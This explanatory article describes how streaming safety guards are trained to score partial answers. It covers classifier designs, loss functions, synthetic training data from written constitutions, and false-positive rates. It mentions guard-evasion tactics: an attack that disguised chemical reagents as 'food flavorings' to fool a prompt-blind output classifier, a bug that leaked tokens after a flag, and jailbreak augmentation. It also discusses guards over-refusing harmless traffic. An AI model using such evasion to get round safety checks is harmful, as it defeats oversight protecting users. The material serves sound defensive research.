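# How streaming guards are trained to tell harmful continuations from harmless ones

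## What a streaming guard does and why the beginning of an answer is hard to judge

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and most chat services show each token to the user as soon as it is written. Companies that run these models often add a guard, a classifier that looks for harmful content. Most guards need the complete answer before they can judge it, so the company must either show the text immediately and risk withdrawing it after the user has read it, or hold back the whole answer until the check is over. A streaming guard avoids both problems by scoring the answer token by token as the model writes it, and it can stop the answer midway.

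*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the streaming guard that Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic keeps that guard's weights private, but Alibaba's Qwen Team published the weights of Qwen3Guard-Stream along with its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) released a guard with only 0.8 billion parameters in *HaloGuard 2.0*. All three guards have to judge the beginnings of answers that could still turn out harmless or harmful, and how well they do it depends largely on their training examples.

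### From text to score

The guard usually receives the user's prompt followed by the prefix, which is the part of the answer written so far. As it processes this text, the language model inside the guard computes a hidden state for each token: a long list of numbers that summarises everything up to and including that token. In an ordinary language model, a last layer turns this list into a prediction of the next token. Lenin and colleagues removed that layer and put a far smaller one in its place, which turns the same list into a probability of harm:

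$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are the learned weights of the small layer, and the softmax turns its two outputs, safe and unsafe, into probabilities that add up to one. The hidden state holds 1,024 numbers, so $W$ has 2,048 weights. Nearly all the processing of the text happens in the layers below this one.

A streaming guard needs little compute because the model processes text strictly from left to right. The state at token $t$ depends only on the prompt and the first $t$ tokens of the answer, so a single pass gives a score for every prefix, and each new token takes one more step. The Qwen Team compared this with sending the whole growing answer to a full-answer guard again after every 32 tokens. The streaming guard's running time grew almost in proportion to the length of the answer, while that of the repeated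 checks grew much faster.

Streaming guards differ in design. Qwen3Guard-Stream has one small classifier for the prompt and another for the answer, and grades text as safe, controversial or unsafe. *PGuard* (2026) puts the scoring layer inside the model that writes the answer, so the pass that predicts the next token also supplies the hidden state for judging the text so far. It sets a separate threshold for each category of harm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) also reuse the writing model's hidden states in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They estimate that a scoring layer that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion per token.

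Unlike most guards, Anthropic's 2025 guard has an output classifier that receives the answer without the prompt, which a separate classifier checks. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this by telling the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless without the question. Their replacement scores the answer together with the prompt. Hired attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, or roughly half as many per query. Two is a small count, and the new system also scored answers with a larger model, so adding the prompt may not explain all of the improvement. Including the prompt also creates a risk that the guard will learn to judge the question and ignore the answer, which is known as the prompt shortcut.

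### What happens when the guard fires

*FreoStream* (2026) defines the guard's basic job as judging, at each token, whether the answer is safe or unsafe, and either letting it continue or blocking it. The first unsafe judgement ends the answer. The simplest guard blocks the answer as soon as a single score reaches a fixed threshold.

Sharma and colleagues note that the system cannot reverse a decision to stop an answer. The user never sees the rest, and no later evidence can show that the answer was safe. The highest score therefore determines whether the answer is stopped. A safe answer of 600 tokens may get 599 low scores and still be cut off mid-sentence because of one high score. Cunningham and colleagues give the same warning about a single token with a spuriously high score.

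A company can limit the effect of false alarms, though this has drawbacks. Lenin and colleagues leave the action to the application, which may stop the stream, replace the remainder with a safe text, or let the answer finish and send it for review. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a scoring layer that takes little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them itself. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the scoring layer could raise many false alarms without causing many refusals.

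Other systems hold text back briefly. *SentGuard* (2026) judges whole sentences and, according to *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026), releases each chunk only after the classifier has passed it. The Qwen Team tried keeping a 40-token buffer, rolling the answer back after an alarm and letting the model try again up to five times. Users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average when the model answered directly, and about 101 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Some rules combine several token scores before stopping an answer. The simplest case, where one alarm ends the answer for good, is still the one to keep in mind because it shows what the training has to achieve.

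### Two answers with the same opening

Suppose a user asks how phishing works. Two possible answers begin with the same paragraph, which explains that a phishing email imitates a company the reader trusts, invents a reason to hurry and asks for a password. The rest of one answer covers the warning signs and how to check a sender's address, while the rest of the other contains a deceptive message, ready to send.

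A continuation is the text that follows a given prefix. The warning-signs answer is a safe continuation, which is harmless text that follows a harmless prefix, even though the same prefix could have led to harm. In the ready-to-send answer, the onset, or the point where harm begins, is the first word of the deceptive message. A safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt, such as these two, form a matched pair if they are about equally long and similarly worded. The warning-signs answer is also a boundary-harmless example, which is a permitted text that shares its topic and vocabulary with forbidden ones.

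At the last token of the shared paragraph, the guard has the same input in both cases, so it must return the same score however it was trained. A guard that stops the ready-to-send answer there also stops the warning-signs answer. Whether it should stop there depends on how often such openings lead to harmful answers. If one in 200 did (an invented figure), the guard would cut off 199 harmless answers to prevent a single harmful one. In a chemistry example from Lenin and colleagues, an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" may turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure.

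Builders disagree about what the score of such an opening should mean, and each meaning requires different training labels. Sharma and colleagues train their classifier to predict from a prefix whether the full answer will be harmful, so the right score for the phishing paragraph is the chance that a deceptive message follows. Lenin and colleagues' guard estimates whether the answer so far is unsafe, so the right score is close to zero because nothing in the paragraph is forbidden.

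For ordinary classifiers it is enough to count two errors. The false-positive rate is the share of safe answers that the guard flags, and the miss rate is the share of unsafe answers that it never flags. Streaming adds errors of timing. A premature stop cuts off an answer that would have stayed safe, or cuts off an unsafe answer before its onset. A late stop ends an unsafe answer only after the user has seen harmful text. In the phishing example the cases fall out like this:

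| Where the guard fires | Warning-signs answer | Ready-to-send answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Correct | Miss |
| In the shared opening | Premature stop and false positive | Premature stop, though it counts as a catch |
| At the start of what follows | Premature stop and false positive | Correct |
| Further on | Premature stop and false positive | Late stop, though it counts as a catch |

The right-hand column is difficult to score because a tally that records only whether the guard fired at some point counts three quite different outcomes as full successes, including the one where the user receives most of the deceptive message.

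Some delay is hard to avoid. Lenin and colleagues' guard scores one token while the writing model is already producing the next, and they acknowledge that whenever it catches a harmful answer, the user has already seen the tokens between the start of the harm and the alarm. They recommend holding back a short buffer of tokens for the most dangerous topics. The software around the guard can add to the delay. When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its 2025 system, a bug let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

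### Hundreds of chances to be wrong

A full-answer guard makes one decision per answer. A streaming guard makes one per token, and a safe answer survives only if all of them go well. Suppose that each token of a safe answer had a 0.01% chance of setting off a false alarm, independently of the others. The chance that an answer of 600 tokens gets through is then 0.9999 multiplied by itself 600 times, and the chance of a wrongful stop is

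$$1 - 0.9999^{600} \approx 5.8\%.$$

If a guard checks every token and wrongly flags one in ten thousand, with independent errors, it will stop about 6% of safe 600-token answers and about 18% of safe 2,000-token answers. Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. To keep wrongful stops of 600-token answers down to that rate, a guard could raise only one false alarm in roughly 1.2 million tokens.

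A real guard's scores are not independent, so this calculation does not predict how one would behave. Neighbouring tokens share almost the whole prefix and have similar hidden states, so false alarms tend to come in clusters, which means fewer answers are affected. If the same 0.01% of tokens set off alarms but always in runs of twenty, only about 0.3% of answers would contain a run. If the guard flagged either every token of an answer or none, the figure would be 0.01%. Independence is close to the worst case for a given error rate per token, and the 5.8% illustrates why that rate has to be low.

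*SentGuard* attributes stray high scores to the small unit of judgement, arguing that fragments of meaning lead to unstable decisions and frequent false positives, especially when the evidence of harm builds up slowly. *NExT-Guard* (2026) claims that training on token-level labels teaches guards to react to isolated keywords, and gives the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream as an example. Both papers propose rival designs, so their criticisms call for some caution. Still, the concern fits the phishing example reasonably well, because "password" and "urgent" will appear in both answers, and a guard that has learned the words without the context has hundreds of opportunities to misjudge them.

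### Training on finished answers, judging unfinished ones

The simplest training data for a guard consists of complete answers, each with a response-level label, which is a single verdict of safe or unsafe for the whole text. A token-level label gives a separate verdict for each token or prefix. Response-level labels are much easier to collect, but a guard trained only on complete answers has not learned to score the partial answers it receives in a stream. In training, the phishing paragraph always came with an ending. When the guard receives the paragraph without one, it treats it as an entire answer that describes a phishing email and then breaks off, and its training did not establish what score such a text should get.

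Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, call this the gap between training and inference (the use of a trained model). To measure how much this gap can hurt performance, they trained several classifiers on complete answers from their dataset FineHarm, then tested each one on both finished answers and growing prefixes. In the prefix test, an answer counted as harmful once the classifier had flagged a set number of tokens. The researchers chose this number, between one and ten, to give the best results on separate data.

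Their largest classifier, built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, did much worse on prefixes than on finished text. Its macro F1, a combined measure of accuracy on safe and harmful answers with a maximum of 100, fell from 92.75 to 78.60. The drop came entirely from safe answers, of which it wrongly flagged 6.7% when it judged finished text and 36.8% when it judged prefixes. The share of harmful answers it caught rose from 92.3% to 98.4%. Classifiers built on smaller versions of Qwen2.5 also wrongly flagged more safe answers when judging prefixes, but the increases were smaller: from 3.2% to 12.4% for the smallest and from 1.9% to 20.8% for the middle one.

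Li and colleagues had argued that guards of this kind would stop harmful answers late, since they are most accurate when they have most of the text. Their table shows that the classifier is far too quick to flag unfinished answers as harmful. It may also stop harmful answers late, but the table does not measure timing.

The unfinished text may not be the only cause of the extra false positives. The classifier judges a finished answer once, but in the prefix test it judges the answer again at every token, and the safe answers in FineHarm average about 216 words. These repeated judgments would produce more false positives even if the classifier were as accurate on every prefix as on a complete text. The experiment cannot separate the two effects. The distinction hardly matters to a company that plans to run an existing full-answer guard on a live stream, because both effects would be present.

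A guard trained on prefixes can do much better. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3Guard-Stream on token-level labels, and its average F1 on English answers was 1.9 to 2.8 points below that of the full-answer Qwen3Guard of the same size. The team attributes the gap to partial context and to the lighter token-by-token classifier, which has to work under tight time limits. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 14-point drop reported by Li and colleagues, because the test sets differ, but they suggest that most of the loss is avoidable.

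## Generating harmful and harmless examples from written rules

Training a guard on prefixes requires many harmful and harmless answers to take the prefixes from. Anthropic used language models to generate these answers from a constitution, a written list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. Sharma and colleagues value this method partly because they can respond quickly to a new threat by editing the list and generating fresh examples instead of collecting them by hand. They describe the procedure in outline and withhold some details for security. Lenin and colleagues built their guard's first training corpus in a similar way. They took their much longer constitution from an earlier guard that checks only prompts, which Sangameswaran, S and Lenin describe in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026).

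### Forbidden and permitted content

Sharma and colleagues publish the constitution for a guard against chemical weapons. Its forbidden list covers conversations about acquiring, producing, preparing for release or weaponizing the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly. It also covers ways around the controls on buying such chemicals.

The permitted list is much longer and has three groups. Harmless chemistry includes cleaning products, the colours of fireworks, high-school laboratory procedures and "very basic or vague" information about chemical weapons. Harmless non-chemistry covers topics from string theory to making a sandwich. Harmful non-chemistry includes phishing, ransomware and homemade guns, which are dangerous but fall outside this guard's narrow purpose, so it should let them pass. Under this constitution, the ready-to-send phishing message from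 the previous section would count as a harmless example.

Some permitted entries, such as "Purification of natural gas", "Ordering a product on Amazon" and "Developing release systems for a computer program", use phrases from the forbidden list in a harmless context. They are presumably included because a guard that treated "purification" or "release systems" as a sign of chemical weapons would get these examples wrong in training.

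### From the lists to labelled answers

The examples come from a helpful-only model, a language model that has learned to follow requests but not to refuse dangerous ones, because an ordinary assistant would refuse many of the requests. The model writes queries that span the constitution's categories, then writes harmful and harmless outputs for them. The examples are already labeled because the constitution specifies in advance what kind of text the model should produce.

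Those labels are right only if the model complies, and even helpful-only models sometimes refuse. A refusal labeled as a harmful answer would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful. Sharma and colleagues therefore prompt a language model to find and remove accidental refusals, and they recommend removing off-topic answers too. Refusals can be hard to spot. When Sangameswaran and colleagues used language models to translate their prompts, one model refused in Swahili, and an English keyword filter missed the refusal, which entered the corpus with a harmless label. They now compare the meaning of each translation with a bank of 16 typical refusals.

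Anthropic's pipeline then multiplies the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, varying the system prompt (the instructions an operator places before a conversation), and applying known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. One example may undergo several of these changes at once. Each new version keeps its label because the meaning stays the same. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, classifiers generally caught more attacks as the number of transformations or the amount of training data grew.

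Harmful and harmless examples need the same augmentations. Sangameswaran and colleagues at first translated only the harmful prompts, and their guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. They now translate harmless prompts too, and wrap both kinds in the same role-play frames and code blocks.

Finally, Sharma and colleagues add pools of benign text that do not come from the constitution. Outside contractors supplied this text, and Anthropic did not use its customers' conversations. For the prototype, the pool consisted of preference-modelling datasets, which record the answers people prefer when given several. The benign text represents ordinary traffic, which makes up nearly everything a guard processes in use.

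An answer leaves this process with only a response-level label, which the output classifier's training then applies to every prefix.

A classifier's earlier training may also affect what it treats as harmful. Sharma and colleagues built classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the version without any assistant training performed best. They suggest that a model with the usual safety training may treat all talk of explosives as harmful, even though the constitution forbids only content about chemical weapons.

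### What the permitted list adds

The permitted list affects both how innocent users are treated and how many attacks the guard catches, because a company has to set the guard's threshold high enough to keep false positives within a limit. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose a guard gives too many harmless chemistry answers a score of 0.9. The threshold then has to be above 0.9, and an attack that scores 0.8 gets through. If better training brings those harmless answers down to 0.3, the company can lower the threshold to 0.5 and catch the attack without refusing more innocent users.

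Sharma and colleagues retrained their chemical-weapons classifiers without the examples generated from the permitted list, but kept the same pool of benign text. Robustness, the share of jailbreak attempts that the classifiers catch at a fixed limit on false positives, fell by over 40%. General benign text evidently cannot replace harmless text generated from written rules. However, dropping the examples presumably also made the training set smaller, which may account for part of the drop, since the same paper found that more data helps.

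They then removed one group of permitted content at a time. Every removal hurt performance, especially for the output classifier, but no single group mattered most for both classifiers. The benefit of harmless chemistry is easy to see. Without harmful content unrelated to chemistry, a classifier may learn to flag wrongdoing in general instead of chemical weapons. It is more surprising that removing everyday topics hurt performance, because the benign pool remained and presumably included many of the same topics. The output classifier may depend more on permitted examples because it doesn't see the question and has to tell a lesson on purification from a recipe for a weapon using only the answer.

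The permitted list can also grow in response to mistakes. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues looked for harmless topics that a classifier refused too often, added them to the list and retrained the classifier. This reduced false positives.

### Refusal rates in 2025

The refusal figures published in 2025 vary widely. Sharma and colleagues' prototype, which outside attackers spent thousands of hours trying to break, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers had prioritized robustness and acknowledge that this rate was impractical. Their later system, which targeted chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. It still stopped 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the same Claude model without classifiers.

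The team greatly expanded the permitted list between the two systems, but much else changed as well, so it is unclear how much the harmless data contributed to the drop in refusals.

| System | Subject of the constitution | Classifiers built from | Effect on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 44% refused |
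| Later method with the prototype's constitution | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 1.74% false positives |
| Later method with a new constitution | Chemical weapons | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 points more refusals |

The narrower subject explains little of the fall, because the rate had already dropped to about 1.74% with the prototype's constitution (middle row). Besides expanding the permitted list, Sharma and colleagues used more training data and more kinds of augmentation, improved the training settings, switched to a different underlying model and recalibrated the thresholds. They did not make these changes one at a time, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the data.

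Changing the thresholds alone can greatly change such figures. For the chemical-weapons system, the limits allowed false positives on up to 5% of single-turn queries from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Cunningham and colleagues later built a system of the same general design and generated its training data by the 2025 recipe, but they set the thresholds for a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. The system refused 0.073% of production traffic, although its constitution covered all four kinds of weapons. The classifiers were not identical, so this is not a controlled comparison either, but it suggests that a company can cut refusals sharply by moving the threshold, normally while missing more attacks. Better examples offer a way to cut refusals without missing more attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues name synthetic data aimed at the intended boundary as a direction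 for future work.

The classifiers block chemistry conversations more often than general traffic, which an overall average doesn't show. Sharma and colleagues ran the chemical-weapons system on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. Claude refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. On exam questions, the false-positive rate rose with difficulty, from 1.50% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, to 26.05% on those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

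Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to the classifiers' limited grasp of advanced science. They support this by showing that larger classifiers generally flag fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness. The constitution may also contribute. Most of its permitted chemistry concerns household products, industry and school lessons, so the classifiers probably saw little advanced chemistry labeled harmless and may have learned to treat technical difficulty as a warning sign. Adding graduate-level chemistry to the permitted list and retraining would show how much of the 26% comes from the training data.

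### Harmless examples close to forbidden ones

The obvious remedy for such errors is to train on harmless text that closely resembles forbidden text, though Anthropic's experience shows that this can go wrong. The prototype's training data included attacks from automated red teaming, in which a language model invents jailbreaks and tries them on a target system. To balance these attacks, Sharma and colleagues can add a nearly equal number of benign questions about dangerous subjects, such as what sarin gas is or whether international law bans chemical weapons. When they use this material, the two together generally make up less than 2% of the training examples.

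The chemical-weapons system was trained without any of the generated "benign" examples because, in preliminary experiments, they were too close to the constitution's forbidden categories and added noise to the labels. The constitution permits basic information about chemical weapons but forbids conversations that explain how to produce sarin. The noise could arise when a generated conversation opens with a harmless question and drifts into production while keeping its harmless label. The classifier would then get similar texts with opposite labels, which would pull its scores for both towards the middle.

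Many of the attacks strayed so far from the original question that the answers no longer addressed it, and classifiers trained on every apparently successful attack refused too many harmless prompts. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept an attack only if its answer overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer to the original question. The overall evidence on red-teaming data is mixed, because they also report that such data improved the classifiers for the prototype's constitution, including the version with the 1.74% rate.

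The similarity between harmful and harmless examples is probably not itself the problem. Boundary-harmless examples, which resemble harmful ones, make up 47.9% of the prompt corpus that Sangameswaran and colleagues built. For each forbidden subcategory, their constitution lists words that also appear in legitimate text and the legitimate uses that a guard is most likely to mistake for harmful ones. The arson entry lists words such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and legitimate uses such as fire investigation and fire-science teaching. A language model then writes a harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart that share much of their vocabulary. Since "accelerant" appears under both labels, the guard cannot use the word to tell them apart.

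Examples this close to the boundary are useful only if their labels are right. Sangameswaran and colleagues give each harmless counterpart a legitimate angle, such as law, history or forensics, and tie it to real statutes, cases or incidents. Their pipeline rejects or rewrites any boundary-harmless example that contains usable instructions. They also warn against examples that are too general, which do little to show the guard where the boundary lies. Anthropic advises keeping benign queries away from the boundary, but this is meant to avoid noise from unreliable labels, so a team that can check its labels well can work closer to the boundary.

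Sangameswaran and colleagues also criticise Anthropic for putting all harmless data in a single pool. They argue that this confuses false positives on legitimate text near a forbidden topic with false positives on everyday text. The criticism is only partly fair. Anthropic's permitted list separates harmless chemistry from everyday topics, and entries like the purification of natural gas seem to target vocabulary shared with harmful text. But the published list doesn't link each forbidden item to the harmless text most easily confused with it.

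### The pools in HaloGuard's first corpus

Lenin and colleagues applied the same constitution to answers. Its 46 policies, 29 for harmful subjects and 17 for ordinary ones, divide into 2,940 subcategories. They took prompts from the earlier corpus and generated answers with several language models, some with normal safety training and some with less. Using several models makes it harder for the guard to rely on any one model's writing style. The resulting 478,532 answers fall into three pools.

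| Pool | Answers | Share | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 264,059 | 55.2% | Teaching the guard what to flag |
| Boundary-harmless | 180,301 | 37.7% | Preventing alarms on legitimate answers about sensitive topics |
| Ordinary | 34,172 | 7.1% | Preventing alarms on everyday answers, such as one that uses "shoot" for photography |

Answers are pooled by prompt but labelled by their own content, so the harmful pool can include safe answers, such as refusals and harmless explanations. That pool holds 264,059 answers, but only 144,721 answers in the whole corpus, or 30.2%, are unsafe. At least 119,338 answers in the harmful pool, or 45% of it, must therefore be safe.

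In Anthropic's pipeline, Sharma and colleagues remove refusals because they spoil examples that should be harmful. Lenin and colleagues keep 94,455 refusals, almost a fifth of their corpus. The labels in this corpus refer to the answer itself, so a refusal is a good example of a safe answer.

The boundary-harmless pool also varies in depth across the levels the constitution distinguishes: overviews, step-by-step explanations and technical detail. For phishing, an overview might explain why urgent messages work, a step-by-step answer might show how to check a suspicious email, and a technical one might describe how mail servers verify a sender. All three are safe but share vocabulary with the ready-to-send deceptive message. Without safe answers about phishing, the guard could learn to treat the whole topic as harmful, and if the only safe answers were overviews, it could learn to treat detail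 as harmful. Safe answers at several depths may help it learn to distinguish permitted explanation from usable help with phishing.

That point differs between policies. Sangameswaran and colleagues allow only a narrow range of harmless text close to chemical weapons and a much broader range close to fraud or drugs. For some sensitive subjects, the constitution may specify only overview-level boundary-harmless examples. The guard is then trained on little or no safe technical text on those subjects, so it may still treat technical detail as a sign of harm, as Anthropic's classifiers perhaps did on GPQA.

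Many answers also start with generalities and become more specific, so a guard that has seen plenty of safe overviews should give such openings low scores. After training on the three pools alone, Lenin and colleagues' guard still wrongly flagged 23.0% of the safe answers in six public benchmarks. Some of these false positives came from the prompt shortcut, in which the guard raises an alarm at or near the first token whatever the answer contains. Lenin and colleagues report that more boundary-harmless data does not remove these errors, and that the guard must be trained on safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt.

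## Training on one label for the whole answer

The easiest way to label a prefix is to give it the finished answer's label, as Anthropic did in 2025. If the finished answer is unsafe, every prefix counts as unsafe, starting with the first token. A 600-token answer then supplies 600 training targets, and nobody has to find where the harm begins.

*Run One, Get Two* (2026), which describes a guard for models that run on a user's own machine, warns that a guard trained only on complete answers may classify finished answers accurately but still fail to catch unsafe content early.

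Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *ADTGuard* that copying the whole answer's label marks harmless openings as unsafe. That is a mistake if the score describes the text so far. But Sharma and colleagues' classifier predicts how the answer will end, so the outcome is the right label even for a harmless opening. To learn this prediction, a guard also needs examples of harmless openings that stayed harmless.

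### Anthropic's 2025 loss

Training adjusts the guard's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its scores are from the labels. For an answer of $T$ tokens with label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), Sharma and colleagues use

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{CE}(y, p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the score after $t$ tokens. CE is the cross-entropy, which equals $-\ln p_t$ for a harmful answer and $-\ln(1-p_t)$ for a harmless one. A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the answer is harmful and 2.30 if it is harmless. A score of 0.99 on a harmless answer costs 4.61, so the loss rises steeply with misplaced confidence.

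The other term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, weighted by $\lambda$. It serves as regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting the labels too narrowly. The model has to remain able to predict text while it learns to classify, and this presumably preserves some of its original knowledge of language.

The formula sums over tokens, so a 600-token answer has ten times as many terms as a 60-token answer. Wei and colleagues instead average within each answer, so that every answer counts equally regardless of length.

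### From each score to the highest score so far

The simplest choice for $p_t$ is the guard's own score at token $t$. Each token then has its own term in the loss, which keeps training stable. However, this loss counts a false alarm as just one wrong score among hundreds, while in use a single false alarm ends the answer.

Sharma and colleagues therefore also use the cumulative maximum, the highest score the guard has given up to that point. Suppose a safe answer of 600 tokens gets low scores except for one spike of 0.9 at token 100. With the direct score, the spike adds about 2.3 to the loss. With the cumulative maximum, the score stays at 0.9 for the rest of the answer, so each of the 501 tokens from there on adds 2.3. An early false alarm therefore adds more to the loss than a late one, which makes sense because it takes more of the answer away from the user. For a harmful answer, by contrast,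 a low score on the polite closing sentence adds no penalty once the guard has given the harmful passage a high score.

The researchers found that the cumulative maximum improved performance, but it can make training unstable. All 501 terms in the example act on the score of one token, and the other 500 tokens get no correction from them. The loss therefore starts with the direct score and moves gradually to the maximum:

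$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} s_\tau$$

Here $s_t$ is the guard's score at token $t$. The weight $\omega$ rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Halfway through training, it is two-thirds, so a token with a score of 0.1 that follows an earlier peak of 0.7 counts as 0.5. By the time the loss depends on the peaks alone, the guard should already give every token a reasonable score.

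### What the guard learns about a shared opening

Now suppose that $n$ training answers begin with the same harmless prefix and $k$ of them turn out harmful. The guard has the same input each time, so it has to give the prefix the same score $p$ in all of them. With the direct score, the prefix's last token adds

$$\ell(p) = -k\ln p - (n-k)\ln(1-p)$$

to the total loss. The slope of this function is $-k/p + (n-k)/(1-p)$, which is zero only at

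$$p = \frac{k}{n}.$$

The best score is thus the share of the prefix's training continuations that are harmful. If the phishing paragraph is followed once by the deceptive message and once by the warning signs, the best score is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues describe this case and object that the loss pushes the score to 0.5 even though the prefix is harmless. The best score is 0.1 if one continuation is harmful and nine are safe, and 1 if the only continuation in the training data is harmful.

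This is the first way safe continuations reduce false positives. A guard that fires at 0.3 would stop every answer that opens with the phishing paragraph if it had learned a score of 0.5 for that paragraph, but would let them all continue if it had learned 0.1. The extra safe answers lower the average, so nobody has to relabel the paragraph or mark where the harm starts.

They do not make the score accurate for real traffic. The share $k/n$ depends on the training set, which builders fill with harmful answers because they need many examples. If one in 200 such openings leads to harm in practice, the forecast should be 0.005, and a guard would need 199 safe continuations for each harmful one to learn that from copied labels. A company can correct for part of this by raising the threshold, but the same threshold applies to all openings, and some have many safe continuations in the training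 data while others have hardly any.

Exact repetition is also rarer than the derivation assumes. Two generated answers on phishing will probably not share a whole paragraph word for word. In practice, the guard gives similar scores to openings with similar hidden states, so $k/n$ is better understood as the harmful share among openings that it can barely tell apart. The first few tokens are an exception, because many answers begin with the same stock phrases. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier doesn't receive the prompt, so its best score for a stock phrase is roughly the harmful share of all the training answers that begin with it. For a guard that does receive the prompt, the best score depends instead on the harmful share among answers to similar prompts. If nearly all the training answers to dangerous prompts are harmful, such a guard minimizes this loss by scoring answers to those prompts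 close to 1 at the first token, which is the prompt shortcut.

The cumulative maximum lowers the score of a shared opening further, though it does not remove the problem. Take one harmful and one safe answer with a common prefix of $m$ tokens, after which the safe answer runs for another $r$ tokens. Suppose that the guard recognises the harmful continuation at once and gives the safe one low scores. The safe answer then carries the prefix's score through all its remaining tokens, and the best score for the prefix falls from one half to

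$$p = \frac{m}{2m + r}.$$

With a prefix of 20 tokens, this gives 0.4 for a safe remainder of 10 tokens and 0.09 for one of 180. A long safe continuation therefore lowers the opening's score much more than a short one, which may partly explain why the cumulative maximum helped. In the harmful answer, though, the loss still pushes the opening's score upwards. At token 10, the highest score so far can only come from the first ten tokens, so recognising harm later does not reduce the loss there.

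### Weighting the tokens by their scores

Cunningham and colleagues change the loss so that a harmless opening can keep a low score even in a harmful answer. They work with the logit $z_t$, the guard's raw output before it is converted to a probability. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, $-3$ to about 0.05 and $+3$ to about 0.95. They train a linear scoring layer on exchanges that have one label each, with two modifications.

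One modification replaces each logit during training with $\bar z_t$, the average over the latest 16 tokens, so that only consistent evidence counts. The other gives each token's cross-entropy a weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{u}\exp(\bar z_u/\tau)}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a logit into a probability, and the weights of all tokens in the answer sum to 1. The temperature $\tau$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on high scores. At a very low temperature, only the highest-scoring token matters, and at a very high temperature, all tokens count equally.

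A small example without the averaging shows the effect. Suppose a harmful answer has 20 opening tokens that score $-3$ and 10 harmful tokens that score $+3$, as one would want. Each opening token's weight is proportional to $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$, and each harmful token's to $e^{3} \approx 20.1$. Together the 20 opening tokens get $1.0/(1.0 + 200.9)$, or about 0.5% of the weight. If a safe answer has 29 tokens at $-3$ and one false spike at $+3$, the spike gets $20.1/(20.1 + 1.4)$, or about 93%.

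| Answer of 30 tokens | Where the weight goes | Loss with equal weights | Loss with score-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: 20 tokens at −3, then 10 at +3 | 0.5% to the harmless opening | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Safe: 29 tokens at −3, one at +3 | 93% to the false spike | 0.15 | 2.85 |

With equal weights, the ideal scores for the harmful answer produce a high loss, almost all of it from the opening, which the guard correctly scored as harmless. The false spike produces little loss, even though in use it would end a safe answer. With the score-based weights, the false spike produces a higher loss than the ideal scores.

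Score-based weights also change how training affects an opening that harmful and safe answers share. Suppose a safe answer has the same 20-token opening and stays at $-3$ for all 30 tokens. With equal weights, the harmful answer pushes the opening's score up about 20 times as strongly as the safe answer pushes it down. With score-based weights (held fixed while the scores change), the safe answer pushes it down about seven times as strongly as the harmful answer pushes it up. Unlike the cumulative maximum, the weighting compares the opening with the whole answer, including later harmful tokens.

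Cunningham and colleagues considered weighting tokens by the absolute value of the logit, but rejected this because it would have given heavy weight to the opening tokens of a harmful answer when the guard confidently and correctly scored them as harmless.

The weighted loss allows a low score on the opening but does not require one. If the guard gave all 30 tokens of the harmful answer a score of $+3$, the loss would be 0.05, slightly less than the 0.06 for the ideal scores. A high score on the opening raises the loss only when the answer is safe, so a guard trained without safe answers to dangerous prompts could flag every answer to such a prompt from the first token and still have a very low loss. The weighted loss reduces the number of safe continuations a guard needs, perhaps by a lot, but the guard still needs some.

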